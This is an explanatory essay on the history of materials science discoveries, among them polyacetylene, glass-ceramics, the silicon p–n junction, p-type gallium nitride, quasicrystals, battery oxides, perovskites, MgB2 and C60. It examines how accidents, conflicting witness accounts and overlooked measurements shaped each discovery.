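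A few of these researchers already had similar ideas. Zhongxian Zhao in Beijing had argued since 1977 that Tc could exceed 40 K, and he recognised the importance of the Zurich paper partly because of its Jahn–Teller argument. Chu told Garisto that the material was exactly what his group had been looking for. The means of making and measuring such a superconductor had also existed for decades, as Holton points out.

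But researchers who can repeat an experiment in weeks might never have thought of doing it. Chemists in Bordeaux had worked on layered copper oxides in 1973, and Soviet chemists had done so by 1979. Raveau (2002) states that he and Michel had made the superconductor La2−xBaxCuO4 and had studied its metallic conductivity from 1980. Accounts differ on how far they cooled it. Muller and Bednorz mention only measurements above 300 K, whereas Chu says that the French group went down to 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Either way, they stopped more than 40 degrees above the temperature at which it becomes superconducting. Chemists interested in catalysis had no reason to cool it further with liquid helium, and specialists in superconductivity were not reading about catalysts.

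The 1986 paper appeared in June and, by Garisto's account, received no citations for the rest of the year, which also suggests that no rival was about to publish. A physicist who copied the better-known French compound exactly and cooled it would not have found superconductivity. Someone would very likely have cooled the right copper oxide eventually, because several laboratories knew how to make it and a few researchers were interested in oxide superconductors. A delay of several years seems more plausible than one of a few months.

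The iron compounds show a similar pattern, though the evidence is thinner. Zimmer and colleagues had identified LaFePO and LaFeAsO and their crystal structures roughly a decade before Hosono's group found that they could superconduct. Hosono and colleagues recall that few researchers took notice when they announced a 5 K superconductor containing iron in 2006. Its low Tc gave other laboratories little reason to question their belief about iron, and Hosono's group was still the one to reach 26 K two years later. Two Chinese groups soon replaced lanthanum with samarium and reached 55 K, and in July 2008 Dirk Johrendt's group in Germany reported 38 K in a different family of iron arsenides.

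## Which materials began with a laboratory accident or an unexplained reading?

Bednorz had a lucky accident during synthesis, while Hosono was surprised by a measurement. Five other discoveries began in much the same two ways: a plastic that conducts electricity (polyacetylene), a ceramic made from glass, the junction inside solar cells, the semiconductor in blue lamps, and an alloy whose atoms form an ordered pattern that never repeats. Polyacetylene is the best case for checking how reliable accident stories are, because several of the people involved wrote down what they remembered, and their accounts disagree.

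### A failed polymerisation in Tokyo

Polyacetylene is a long chain of carbon atoms joined by alternating single and double bonds, with one hydrogen atom on each carbon. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry, 2000* (2000), Giulio Natta and his co-workers made it in 1958 by reacting acetylene gas in a catalyst solution. They got a black powder that would not melt or dissolve. Cheetham and colleagues note that pellets pressed from the powder resisted current far less than ordinary plastics, but that the powder form made its electrical properties hard to study.

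In 1967 Hideki Shirakawa, a research associate in Sakuji Ikeda's laboratory at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, was using a similar catalyst to learn how the polymer chains grow. Hyung Chick Pyun, a visiting scientist from South Korea, tried the reaction and did not get a powder. The two men later disagreed about almost every other detail of the experiment.

Shirakawa wrote in his Nobel Prize autobiography, *Hideki Shirakawa*, that the visitor, Pyun, produced "some ragged pieces of a film" and that the catalyst was a thousand times too concentrated. Shirakawa thought he might have written "mol" instead of "mmol", which is a thousandth as much, or that Pyun might have misread the unit. Pyun denied using too much catalyst. In his own account, published by Rasmussen (2021) in *New Insight into the “Fortuitous Error”*, he deliberately slowed the stirrer to grow larger particles, the motor stopped,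 and a silver film formed on the liquid.

Shirakawa (2022), in *Path to the Synthesis of Polyacetylene Films with Metallic Luster*, answered from memory and from his notebooks, which did not record Pyun's run. He agreed that the stirrer had stopped, but remembered the product as something like a black rag. By his account, the famous excess of catalyst came one to two weeks after Pyun's run, when he and his students deliberately raised the concentration a thousandfold or more and made silvery films. He says he still does not fully understand why Pyun's run failed.

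Popular retellings, such as *Popular information* on the Nobel Prize website and an article by the science writer Philip Ball, leave out the follow-up and present the silvery film as a direct result of the mistake.

| Account | Date | What went wrong | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirakawa, Nobel autobiography | Autumn 1967 | A thousandfold excess of catalyst | Ragged pieces of film |
| *Popular information* | Early 1970s or later | A thousandfold excess of catalyst | A silvery film |
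| Ball | 1967 | The visitor misunderstood and added a thousandfold excess | A rubbery, silvery film |
| Pyun, in Rasmussen | 1967 | The stirrer stopped; the catalyst was normal | A silver film |
| Shirakawa, 2022 | Probably August 1967 | The stirrer stopped; the cause is unclear | A black rag, with silvery films later |

Chemical evidence can sometimes settle disagreements between witnesses. Ball rejects the Roman writer Pliny's tale of traders who made glass by accident on a beach, because a camp fire is not hot enough. Rasmussen tests Pyun's account in a similar way. Natta had run the reaction both with and without stirring and always got powder, and a 1987 study without stirring found true films only at high catalyst concentrations. So a stopped stirrer cannot be the whole explanation, though a still surface does help a film form evenly. At a thousand times the normal catalyst concentration,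 the gas reacts on contact with the catalyst, and the insoluble chains build up there as a mat of tangled fibres.

The colour of the first film is harder to settle. Shirakawa explains that a film grown on open liquid is matt black on both sides because its loose fibres scatter light. It is silvery only where the fibres grow flat against the flask's glass wall. If so, Pyun is unlikely to have seen a silver film on the liquid. But Rasmussen (2022), in *Comments on Shirakawa’s Response*, points out that Shirakawa's 1971 paper acknowledges Pyun for preparing polyacetylene films, which is hard to reconcile with a run that produced only a rag. A ragged, dark film, made with too much catalyst in an unstirred flask, seems to fit most of the evidence.

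The retellings have also been unfair to Pyun. He was 17 years into his career and spoke fluent Japanese, having grown up in Korea under Japanese rule, but several accounts call him a student and some blame the accident on his Japanese.

Ball suggests that the film's metallic look made Shirakawa wonder about metallic properties, but Shirakawa himself says he pursued the film because he wanted to know why the run had failed and because a thin film turned out to be a good specimen for infrared spectroscopy and X-ray diffraction. In just under two years, he used it to work out how the polymer forms, which was what he had set out to do. His papers attracted little attention.

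### From a silvery film to a conductor

Eight years after the accident, Shirakawa met Alan MacDiarmid, a chemist from the University of Pennsylvania. The oral history *Alan G. MacDiarmid* (MacDiarmid and Mody, 2005) describes the meeting. MacDiarmid had just lectured in Tokyo and was showing people golden crystals of polysulphur nitride, (SN)x, a polymer that conducts like a metal. Shirakawa had skipped the lecture but came to the tea afterwards because the head of department had invited him. He said he had something similar, but silvery, and went to fetch it.

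MacDiarmid asked Ken Wynne, his programme officer at the US Office of Naval Research, to pay for a visit by Shirakawa. Wynne objected that MacDiarmid knew nothing about polymers and wanted money for a material because of its colour, but he found the money. The National Academy of Sciences' *Alan G. MacDiarmid* (2024) gives the sum as $21,650. It also describes Shirakawa's films as golden, whereas MacDiarmid and the early papers describe them as silvery or, for one form of the polymer, copper-coloured.

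The Science History Institute's *Alan G. MacDiarmid, Alan J. Heeger, and Hideki Shirakawa* attributes MacDiarmid's interest to chemists' lore that a substance with a metallic sheen probably conducts. But the silvery film was only a semiconductor, with a conductivity of about 10⁻⁵ siemens per centimetre (S/cm), and much of its shine came from having grown against glass. Like Bednorz and Müller's polarons, the sheen was a doubtful reason to study what proved to be the right material.

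The participants also give two different reasons for trying bromine. MacDiarmid recalled that his group washed catalyst residues out of the polyacetylene film and found that the purer samples conducted less, so they inferred that the residues had been acting as dopants. Bromine had already raised the conductivity of (SN)x about tenfold, so they tried it on polyacetylene. Louis, MacDiarmid and colleagues (1977), in *Synthesis of Electrically-Conducting Organic Polymers*, instead cite an observation from Tokyo. Shirakawa and Ikeda had exposed films to bromine or chlorine vapour for a few minutes. The films looked the same afterwards but let through far less infrared light, as a material does when it gains mobile charges. Shirakawa and Ikeda had probably doped the polymer already, but they did not measure its conductivity. Both observations may have led to the bromine experiment.

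On 23 November 1976, Shirakawa and Chwan Chiang, who worked for the physicist Alan Heeger, measured the conductivity of a polyacetylene film while adding bromine. It rose so fast that Chiang could not switch the meter's range in time. Chiang (2003), in *The Bromine Doping of Polyacetylene*, calls this the first doping experiment, so Ball's account, which starts with iodine, omits a step. Accounts also differ on the size of the increase. Shirakawa gave a factor of ten million in 2000 and a hundred thousand in 2022, while the 1977 paper reports about ten thousand for bromine and more than ten million for iodine.

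Part of the confusion comes from the choice of starting conductivity. The best iodine-doped film reached 38 S/cm, more than ten million times the conductivity of the film Louis and colleagues started with, but slightly less than a million times the undoped material's typical value of 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ S/cm. The final conductivity measures the achievement better than the ratio does. It was the highest room-temperature conductivity of any covalent organic polymer, though copper's is more than ten thousand times higher.

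Doping works because of the alternating bonds. Each carbon atom contributes one loosely held electron, and if all the bonds were the same length these electrons could move along the chain as in a metal. The alternation opens an energy gap that holds them back. Iodine takes electrons out of the chain:

[CH]ₙ + (3x/2) I₂ → [CH]ₙˣ⁺ + x I₃⁻

The holes left behind carry the current, while the iodine ions stay roughly where they are. The most conductive film contained 0.22 iodine atoms per carbon atom. If all of that iodine was I₃⁻, the chain had one positive charge for about every 14 carbon atoms. Chiang, Fincher and colleagues (1977), in *Electrical Conductivity in Doped Polyacetylene*, placed the change from insulator to metal at a much lower level, near 1% dopant. Iodine is more suitable than bromine because it reacts more gently. Bromine soon starts adding to the double bonds, which destroys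 their alternation with single bonds.

MacDiarmid first asked another physicist to make the temperature measurements, but he refused and called the result "just a junk effect". MacDiarmid answered that if you know what the junk is and can add it controllably, you call it doping. Heeger agreed to make the measurements.

Cheetham and colleagues class polyacetylene as a known compound whose use came late. They reserve the word "serendipity" for cases such as Teflon and the buckyball, C60. Their classification is right about the composition, which Natta had already made, but it leaves out that the accident produced a form of the polymer that people could handle, measure and admire. The doping was a deliberate experiment.

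### Stookey's overheated furnace

A familiar process also went differently than planned for Donald Stookey, a chemist at Corning Glass Works in New York State. He had developed an image-recording glass containing lithium, silicon and oxygen, with traces of silver and cerium. Ultraviolet light makes the cerium give up electrons, which turn silver ions into silver atoms. When the glass is heated to about 600 °C, the atoms gather into tiny particles, and crystals of lithium metasilicate start to grow on them. Acid dissolves these crystals faster than it dissolves the glass, so Corning could etch fine patterns.

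In 1952 or 1953 (accounts differ), Stookey put a plate of this glass in a furnace set for 600 °C. The controller failed and the temperature rose to about 900 °C. He expected a puddle of glass and a ruined furnace, but found an opaque white plate with its edges still sharp. When he pulled it out with tongs, it slipped, hit the floor and did not break.

At the higher temperature a second compound, lithium disilicate, had crystallised throughout the plate. The crystals locked together before the softening glass could flow, so the plate kept its shape. They were small because there were so many of them. If a cubic centimetre contains a trillion seeds, each crystal can grow only about a thousandth of a millimetre before it meets its neighbours. Glassmakers had long known crystallisation as a defect. In the eighteenth century the French scientist René de Réaumur had turned glass bottles into a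 kind of porcelain by heating them for a long time, but the product was weak, with coarse crystals that grew inwards from the surface.

Fine crystals strengthen glass because glass breaks when a small flaw grows into a crack. The stress needed is roughly

σ = K / √(πa)

where a is the depth of the flaw and K, the toughness, measures how hard it is to extend a crack. In ordinary glass, K is about 0.8 MPa·√m and a crack runs straight through. In a modern lithium disilicate ceramic the crack has to turn around interlocking crystals, and K is about 2.5. For a flaw 0.05 mm deep, the breaking stress rises from about 64 to 200 megapascals.

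Neither the overheating nor the fall to the floor, which served as a strength test, was planned. Stookey's background mattered most afterwards, because he knew that the silver particles acted as seeds and could look for cheaper seeds that needed no light. He found that titanium dioxide worked in other glasses. Corning announced the resulting family of materials, Pyroceram, in 1957 and soon sold it as cookware. This is serendipity in the strict sense, since Stookey was working on a photographic glass and found a strong ceramic.

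### Ohl's cracked silicon

Russell Ohl, an engineer at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, wanted better detectors for short-wave radio. A piece of silicon touched by a metal wire lets current through mainly in one direction, but samples behaved so erratically that many engineers had given up on them. Ohl believed that impurities caused this and had persuaded the company's metallurgists to melt purer silicon for him.

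In February 1940 he was testing a cracked rod of this silicon and noticed that the current changed when light fell on it. A bright lamp produced about half a volt. When he put a turning fan between the lamp and the silicon, the voltage rose and fell as the blades passed, so the cause was the light and not a fault in the wiring. In March he showed the effect to Mervin Kelly, the director of research, and the physicist Walter Brattain, who suggested that the voltage arose at a barrier inside the silicon.

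The voltage came from a barrier at the boundary between two kinds of silicon, not from the crack. One part held slightly more boron, which has one fewer valence electron than silicon and so leaves holes, making the silicon p-type. The other held more phosphorus, which has one more valence electron than silicon and makes it n-type.

Nobody had arranged this. It followed from the way the melt froze. If the liquid stays well mixed, the concentration of an impurity in the solid that forms when a fraction f has frozen is

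C = kC₀(1 − f)^(k−1)

where C₀ is the starting concentration and k is the share of the impurity that the solid accepts from the liquid next to it. For boron k is about 0.8, and for phosphorus about 0.35. Suppose a melt contains twice as much phosphorus as boron. The first solid still has more boron (0.8 against 0.7, in units of the boron in the melt). The rejected phosphorus builds up in the liquid, and after about a quarter of the melt has frozen, the solid changes from p-type to n-type.

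At the boundary, electrons spill into the p-type side and holes into the n-type side, until the charge they leave behind stops the flow. This sets up a voltage,

V = (kT/q) ln(N_A N_D / nᵢ²)

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and q is the charge of an electron. N_A and N_D are the concentrations of the two dopants, and nᵢ is the concentration of electrons in pure silicon, about 10¹⁰ per cubic centimetre at room temperature. With 10¹⁶ atoms of each dopant per cubic centimetre, or one for every five million silicon atoms, V is 0.72 volts. Light creates pairs of electrons and holes, and the field at the junction pulls them apart. This produces a voltage across the rod somewhat below V, which is consistent with Ohl's half a volt.

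The metallurgists Jack Scaff and Henry Theuerer traced the difference between the two kinds of silicon to their impurities. The smell of phosphorus compounds when they cut the n-type material gave them a clue. Ohl applied for a patent on a light-sensitive device in 1941, and Bell Laboratories announced a practical silicon solar cell in 1954.

### Gallium nitride under the electron beam

A p–n junction can also do the reverse and emit light when a current brings electrons and holes together. Gallium nitride has a large enough energy gap for blue light, but its crystals were n-type as grown, and for about twenty years nobody could make them p-type. Magnesium should have worked as a dopant, since it has one fewer valence electron than gallium, but the doped crystals were almost insulating.

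In the late 1980s Hiroshi Amano, a student of Isamu Akasaki at Nagoya University, was examining gallium nitride in an electron microscope when he saw its glow grow stronger. These crystals contained zinc and did not become p-type, although short versions of the story usually say that the electron beam accidentally made magnesium-doped crystals conduct. He and Akasaki then switched to magnesium, which they expected to give up holes more easily, and deliberately exposed the magnesium-doped crystals to the beam. In 1989 they reported p-type gallium nitride with a resistivity of about 35 ohm-centimetres. They had been trying to make it p-type all along, so the discovery is Mertonian.

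They did not know why the beam worked. In 1992 Shuji Nakamura and colleagues at the Nichia company in Japan found that heating magnesium-doped gallium nitride crystals above about 700 °C in nitrogen had the same effect, lowering the resistivity from about a million ohm-centimetres to about two. Reheating the crystals in ammonia made them insulating again. Unlike nitrogen, ammonia contains hydrogen, and manufacturers grow gallium nitride from ammonia.

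Each magnesium atom creates a hole, but a hydrogen atom that enters during growth can fill it with its electron. The remaining proton settles next to the magnesium, forming an electrically neutral pair. The electron beam or heat breaks up this pair. Amano and Akasaki's crystals had therefore contained enough magnesium from the start, but hydrogen had cancelled its effect. Knowing the cause also had practical value, because a furnace can treat whole wafers together, whereas an electron beam treats only a thin layer, one spot at a time.

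### Shechtman's forbidden symmetry

Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist on leave at the US National Bureau of Standards, was studying aluminium alloys cooled so fast that unusual phases could form. On 8 April 1982 he used an electron microscope to examine an alloy in which about 14% of the atoms were manganese. A crystal splits a beam of electrons passing through it into a pattern of spots whose symmetry reflects its own. Shechtman counted ten spots in a ring and wrote "10 Fold???" in his notebook.

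He had a simple mathematical reason for the question marks. An ordinary crystal repeats, so there is a shortest step, of length a, that carries it onto itself. If turning the crystal by 36° left it unchanged, the turned step would also carry the crystal onto itself, and so would the difference between the two steps. But that difference has a length of 2a sin 18°, or about 0.62a, which is shorter than the shortest step. An ordinary crystal therefore cannot have tenfold symmetry, and similar arguments rule out fivefold symmetry and everything above sixfold.

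Twins, which are ordinary crystals grown together at fixed angles, can imitate a forbidden symmetry. Most crystallographers would have stopped at that explanation, but Shechtman tested it by aiming the beam at different small regions of the sample. Every region he tried gave the same pattern, whereas twins should have given different ones. He also tilted the sample and found the other symmetry axes of an icosahedron, a solid with twenty triangular faces.

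Sharp spots can come from an arrangement that never repeats, although the argument about steps assumes repetition. A row of long and short intervals can follow a strict rule (long, short, long, long, short, and so on) without ever repeating and still produce sharp spots. The British crystallographer Alan Mackay had shown in 1982 that a non-repeating pattern of tiles gives tenfold diffraction, but Shechtman was not working from that idea.

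According to Shechtman, his group leader handed him a crystallography textbook and later asked him to leave the group. A journal rejected his first paper, written with Ilan Blech of the Technion in Israel. The two published in November 1984 with Denis Gratias and John Cahn, who had at first suspected twinned crystals. Weeks later the physicists Dov Levine and Paul Steinhardt, who had been developing a theory of such structures, named them quasicrystals.

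The discoverer of quasicrystals was isolated mostly before publication, although retellings often describe him as standing alone against his whole profession for decades. Many laboratories soon saw the pattern too, but the chemist Linus Pauling continued to attribute it to twinned crystals until his death in 1994. His doubts had some basis at first, because the early grains were too small for good X-ray work. They became much harder to justify after 1987, when metallurgists made larger and more perfect quasicrystals. In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography redefined a crystal by its sharp diffraction pattern, without requiring its structure to repeat.

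### Accidents in making and surprises in measuring

| Unplanned event | Step | What the discoverer knew |
|---|---|---|
| A flask of acetylene gave a ragged film | Making | Polyacetylene normally formed a powder, and a thin film would suit infrared spectroscopy |
| A furnace overheated a plate of glass | Making | Glass should slump at 900 °C, and silver particles can seed crystals |
| Silicon produced a voltage under light | Measuring | A uniform piece of silicon should not do this, and impurities affected its behaviour |
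| Gallium nitride brightened under an electron beam | Measuring | The missing ingredient for a blue lamp was a supply of holes |
| An alloy gave a tenfold diffraction pattern | Measuring | Repeating crystals cannot have this symmetry, and twins can imitate it |

Ohl's silicon nearly belongs in both groups, because its junction also formed by accident. But he could not have seen the junction by looking at the rod, whereas the film and the white plate were obviously odd to anyone who knew what the flask or the furnace should have produced.

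Other researchers were in a position to make several of these discoveries first but did not, which is some evidence that the discoverer's knowledge mattered. Shirakawa and Ikeda knew more about polyacetylene than MacDiarmid did, but he had seen bromine improve another conducting polymer, and he worked with a physicist who could measure the result. Researchers in Moscow had seen an electron beam brighten zinc-doped gallium nitride some years before Amano did. In the 1950s metallurgists described an alloy of aluminium, copper and lithium whose X-ray pattern fitted no known crystal structure. The alloy was a quasicrystal, but they left the pattern unexplained.

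An unexpected measurement is usually easier to check than an unexpected product of synthesis. Ohl could switch the lamp on and off, and Shechtman could move the beam to another grain of the same sample. Shirakawa had a ragged film and no reliable record of how Pyun had made it, so he had to vary the conditions until a film formed again.

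## Why were important properties missed in compounds that already existed?

Like the metallurgists who left a quasicrystal's X-ray pattern unexplained in the 1950s, many researchers have made a compound without recognizing what was important about it. Often someone else discovered what it was good for decades later. Cheetham and colleagues think that most breakthroughs in materials science happened this way. Three of their examples are now used in batteries and solar cells, or are being developed for them.

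| Compound | First made | Original reason | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium cobalt oxide, LiCoO2 | 1950s | To study its magnetism | Battery cathode, 1980 |
| Methylammonium lead iodide, CH3NH3PbI3 | 1978 | Curiosity | Solar cell of 3.8% efficiency, 2009 |
| Titanium niobium oxide, TiNb2O7 | Early 1950s | Possible nuclear applications | Battery anode, 2011 |

In UC Santa Barbara's *The Next Breakthrough Material is Being Created Now* (2022), Cheetham and Seshadri conclude that funders should pay for new compounds without worrying too much about their uses. The examples only partly support this advice, because they leave out compounds for which no use was ever found. Some delays were also not mistakes, because the use did not exist yet.

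### Lithium cobalt oxide and the wait for a battery

In 1958, chemists at the Westinghouse Research Laboratories reported making lithium cobalt oxide by replacing some of the cobalt in ordinary cobalt oxide with lithium. They wanted to know how the magnetism depended on the ratio of Co2+ to Co3+. A lithium ion has only one positive charge, so each one that replaces a Co2+ ion causes another cobalt ion to become Co3+. Once half the metal atoms are lithium, all the cobalt is Co3+, and the two metals form alternating layers.

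A rechargeable lithium battery needs a positive electrode, or cathode, that can release lithium ions and take them back without falling apart. Stanley Whittingham demonstrated this with titanium disulphide in 1976. John Goodenough's group at Oxford then reasoned that an oxide would give a higher voltage than a sulphide and be more stable, and chose LiCoO2. When the battery charges, lithium ions leave the layers between the sheets of cobalt and oxygen:

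LiCoO2 → Li₁₋ₓCoO2 + x Li⁺ + x e⁻

For each lithium ion that leaves the cathode, one cobalt ion goes from Co3+ to Co4+. Co4+ attracts electrons strongly, so the cell delivers about 4 volts. The cobalt ions are close enough together for electrons to move between them. Because the cathode is made with lithium already in it, the other electrode can be graphite instead of lithium metal.

A gram of the oxide would store about 274 milliampere-hours of charge if all its lithium could be removed, and the Oxford group at first believed that nearly all of it could. In practice, the oxide releases oxygen when a battery repeatedly removes more than about half of the lithium, which limits the capacity to around 140 milliampere-hours per gram.

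The Westinghouse chemists had changed the charge on cobalt by changing the amount of lithium, which is close to what a battery does. But they set that amount in the furnace and had no reason to remove lithium from a finished crystal. The two papers were 22 years apart, and Whittingham's demonstration came 18 years into that gap, so most of the delay passed before there was a battery to use the material in.

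Overlooking titanium niobium oxide is harder to excuse. Researchers at the Battelle institute identified it in the early 1950s, and others soon mapped which compounds titanium and niobium oxides form together. Lithium-ion batteries went on sale in 1991, but Jian-Tao Han and Goodenough did not propose the compound as an anode, the negative electrode, until 2011. It is now a candidate for batteries that charge quickly.

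### A coloured crystal in Stuttgart

Dieter Weber, a chemist at the University of Stuttgart, made methylammonium lead iodide, bromide and chloride in 1978. These are perovskites, with iodine, bromine or chlorine in place of oxygen and a small organic ion in the gaps between the octahedra. Weber reported that the chloride was colourless and the other two intensely coloured, and he found no significant electrical conductivity.

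The colour was the valuable property, because a strongly coloured solid absorbs visible light. For the next two decades, however, other researchers mostly studied how the organic ions tumble inside the crystal, how the structure changes on cooling and how well the compounds conduct. They found that the bromide and iodide were semiconductors after all. At IBM, David Mitzi and colleagues worked on related tin compounds, which conduct better, and used them in transistors.

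The perovskite solar cell came from a different field, research on dye-sensitised cells. In these cells, which Brian O'Regan and Michael Grätzel made practical in 1991, a thin layer of dye on porous titanium dioxide absorbs light and passes electrons to the oxide. Tsutomu Miyasaka's group in Japan was working on them when Akihiro Kojima, a graduate student from a laboratory that studied the optical properties of halide perovskites, suggested replacing the dye with a perovskite. In 2009 the group reported that a cell made with the iodide converted 3.8% of the energy in sunlight into electricity.

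This choice of device helped because a sensitiser has to absorb light and transfer an electron, but does not have to carry current far. Weber's remark about poor conductivity was therefore not a serious objection, though it might well have put off someone designing an ordinary solar cell. Other groups improved the design and passed 10% efficiency within two or three years, and by 2022 the best cells with a single light-absorbing layer had reached about 25%.

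### A superconductor on the chemist's shelf

Magnesium diboride, MgB2, is a clear case of a valuable property that went untested. Chemists had known the compound since 1953, and Physics Today's *New Conventional Superconductor Found with a Surprisingly High Tc* (2001) notes that anyone could buy the black powder for less than $2 a gram. In January 2001 Jun Akimitsu of Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo announced that it superconducts at 39 K. The previous record for a simple compound of this kind was 23 K, held by Nb3Ge.

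Hulm and Matthias searched the borides for superconductors in the early 1950s, but they had sensible reasons to ignore magnesium diboride. According to Physics World's *New metallic superconductor makes an immediate impact* (2001), almost all the good superconductors among simple compounds of boron, carbon and nitrogen contained transition metals. Compounds with more boron were expected to be poorer conductors, and the transition-metal diborides that Matthias and Hulm tested did not superconduct. Magnesium is not a transition metal, so its diboride looked even less promising.

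Later calculations showed why the related compounds were such a poor guide to MgB2. Its superconductivity depends on holes in the bonds within its boron layers, and a metal that donates more electrons than magnesium fills those holes. Replacing some of the magnesium with aluminium, which has one more valence electron, lowers the Tc.

Synthesis was another obstacle. Zack Fisk, a physicist at Florida State University, told Physics Today that Matthias made his compounds in an arc furnace, where magnesium evaporates long before boron melts. Ted Geballe of Stanford suspected that the magnesium would have turned into an insulating oxide. *Magnesium Diboride* (Canfield and Crabtree, 2003) also gives the difficulty of making the compound as one reason for the delay. But this can explain only why people who made their own samples missed its superconductivity, since anyone else could have cooled the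 commercial powder.

In *On the 20th Anniversary of the Discovery of MgB2 Superconductor*, Akimitsu (2021) recalls Paul Chu telling him that Matthias had checked the diborides for superconductivity but left out MgB2, and that nobody could understand why. This is a recollection of a conversation, so it is weak evidence about what Matthias did. Akimitsu had made a similar mistake. In the late 1980s he told a student that adding calcium to a copper oxide containing bismuth and strontium was pointless, because calcium and strontium ions have the same charge. Hiroshi Maeda then announced an oxide containing both calcium and strontium, with a Tc of 105 K. Although their charges match, the two ions differ in size and occupy different sites in the crystal.

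### What the 1957 measurement could have shown

Chemists had already cooled magnesium diboride below its superconducting transition temperature (Tc) when they published measurements of its heat capacity, the heat needed to warm it by one degree, in 1957. *Superconductivity of magnesium diboride* (Bud'ko and Canfield, 2015) reports that their table runs from about 18 K to 305 K, a range that includes Tc, but that the chemists described no transition. This contradicts a physicist quoted in APS News' *Woodstock West* (2001), who says that nobody had bothered to cool the compound down.

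A superconductor's heat capacity jumps at Tc, so it is tempting to say that the discovery was sitting in the table. Whether it was depends on the size of the jump. In BCS theory this is

ΔC = 1.43 γTc

where γ measures the electrons' contribution to the heat capacity and increases with N, the density of electron states. For magnesium diboride γ is about 2.6 millijoules per mole per kelvin squared, which gives a jump of about 144 millijoules per mole per kelvin. The measured value is 133. At room temperature the compound's total heat capacity is around 50,000 in the same units, so on a graph of the whole range the jump takes up less than 0.3% of the height.

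In *Specific heat of the 38-K superconductor MgB2*, Junod, Wang and colleagues drew such a graph with modern data. They plotted about 8,000 readings between 15 and 300 K, some taken without a magnetic field and some in fields strong enough to weaken or suppress the superconductivity. All the readings fell within the thickness of one line. The jump is visible only in a close-up around Tc, preferably after subtracting the data taken in a strong field.

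A careful reader still had some chance of noticing the transition in the 1957 table. The atoms of a stiff, light solid vibrate very little at 39 K, so the total heat capacity is small, and by a rough estimate the jump at the transition is at least a tenth of it. Readings a degree apart could have shown a jump of that size, but in readings several degrees apart it would look like scatter. The small total also makes the measurement difficult. In the experiment by Junod and colleagues, a milligram of grease holding the sample in place had up to a fifth of the sample's heat capacity at the cold end of the range. So the 1957 data may have contained only a faint trace of the transition.

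The low density of electron states therefore made the compound unattractive to anyone who followed Matthias's rules, and it also made the jump small and easy to miss. Measuring resistance or magnetism would have revealed the superconductivity far more clearly, because both change drastically at Tc even in a poor sample.

### How Akimitsu's group came to test it

Reports from 2001 differ on what the group was doing. Physics World says they were characterising materials to improve the current-carrying ability of known superconductors, not looking for new ones. APS News says they were trying to make a magnesium version of calcium hexaboride, CaB6, using magnesium diboride as one of the starting materials. It calls the discovery partly serendipitous but adds that the discoverers disagreed.

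Akimitsu gives a different account in *Pursuing Higher-Tc Superconductors* (Akimitsu, 2011), a lecture from 2002. He says that he had reached a dead end with copper oxides and went back to metals, using the BCS formula as his guide. Tc is proportional to the Debye temperature, which is usually higher for light elements, so he chose boron. He asked Jun Nagamatsu, an undergraduate, to search for superconductors among compounds of magnesium, titanium and boron. He included titanium because he thought that magnetic ions might play an essential part.

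Nagamatsu soon saw a drop in magnetisation, a sign of superconductivity, but struggled to identify which phase caused it. The signal came from a small part of the sample, and an impurity in the boron, such as carbon, might have formed an unknown superconductor. X-ray diffraction at first showed little magnesium diboride. According to Physics Today, the superconductivity improved as the group reduced the share of transition metal, and the best sample contained none.

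Akimitsu's version is more convincing, partly because he was there. If the group had put magnesium diboride into the furnace, they would probably have identified it easily, and Akimitsu recalls being surprised to learn that chemical suppliers already sold it. He was looking for a superconductor and found one in a compound he had not set out to make, so the discovery is Mertonian. As with the Jahn–Teller effect in Zurich, part of the reasoning was wrong, since titanium contributed nothing, but the part about light elements was right. With an early estimate of 750 K for the compound's Debye temperature, the simplest BCS formula requires a coupling, NV, of about 0.32 to give a Tc of 39 K. With the same coupling and a Debye temperature of 300 K, Tc would be about 16 K.

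Within weeks, Canfield's group at Iowa State University confirmed the superconductivity. The group made the compound with each of boron's two stable isotopes and found that the lighter one raised Tc by about 1 K, which pointed to crystal vibrations as the cause.

### Exxon's carbon clusters

C60 is a hollow molecule of sixty carbon atoms, arranged like the corners of the panels on a football. Andrew Kaldor and his colleagues at the oil company Exxon detected it in 1984 while studying clusters of carbon atoms with a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts molecules by mass. Among clusters of roughly 40 to 100 atoms, they saw only those with an even number. The signal for C60 was about 20% stronger than the signals for neighbouring clusters, but they did not single it out.

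The even numbers were also a clue. If each atom in a closed cage bonds to three others, a cage of n atoms has 3n/2 bonds, which is a whole number only when n is even. David Jones had already imagined hollow carbon molecules in *New Scientist* in 1966, and theorists had published a prediction of a stable sixty-atom cage in 1970. But the Exxon researchers explained their clusters as a form of carbon made of chains.

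Harold Kroto, a chemist at the University of Sussex, was also thinking about long carbon chains. In 1985 he visited Robert Curl and Richard Smalley at Rice University in Texas to find out whether the carbon vapour around stars could produce the chains that astronomers had detected in space. The Rice apparatus worked much like Exxon's. A laser vaporised graphite, a pulse of helium carried the vapour away, and the resulting clusters went into a mass spectrometer.

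The size of the C60 peak in the mass spectrum varied with the experimental conditions, and the Rice group set out to make it as large as possible. They used denser helium and gave the clusters more time to collide before the gas expanded into a vacuum. At the best settings, C60 dominated the spectrum, with C70 a distant second. To explain this, the group proposed that C60 was a closed cage shaped like a soccer ball. A closed cage has no edges, so it survived, while clusters with dangling bonds at their edges kept reacting.

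Exxon's evidence for C60 was weak, an excess of 20% in one peak among dozens of uneven ones, so it would be unfair to say that Exxon simply overlooked it. The Rice group noticed a slight anomaly and changed the experiment until it was pronounced. Neither group had enough C60 to handle. That became possible only in 1990, when Wolfgang Krätschmer and colleagues found a way to make solid C60. A year later, other researchers added potassium to it and obtained a superconductor with a Tc of 18 K.

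### Which step failed, and what would have repaired it?

| What went wrong | Examples | Would a searchable database have helped? | Would routine wide measurement have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody measured the property | Superconductivity in magnesium diboride; lithium storage in the two battery oxides | For the battery oxides, once lithium batteries existed | Yes for magnesium diboride |
| Somebody measured it over the wrong range | The French copper oxides, which nobody cooled far enough | No | Yes |
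| Somebody recorded the sign but did not notice it | C60 at Exxon; perhaps the 1957 heat capacity | Probably not | Only with closer readings or varied conditions |
| Somebody noticed the property before its use existed | The colour of methylammonium lead iodide | Yes, after 1991 | No |

Some cases fit more than one row. Nobody at Westinghouse measured how easily lithium leaves the oxide, and the result would have had no obvious use in 1958. Bismuth telluride is a more extreme case, because physicists had known its structure for decades before theorists described the kind of surface conduction that later made it famous.

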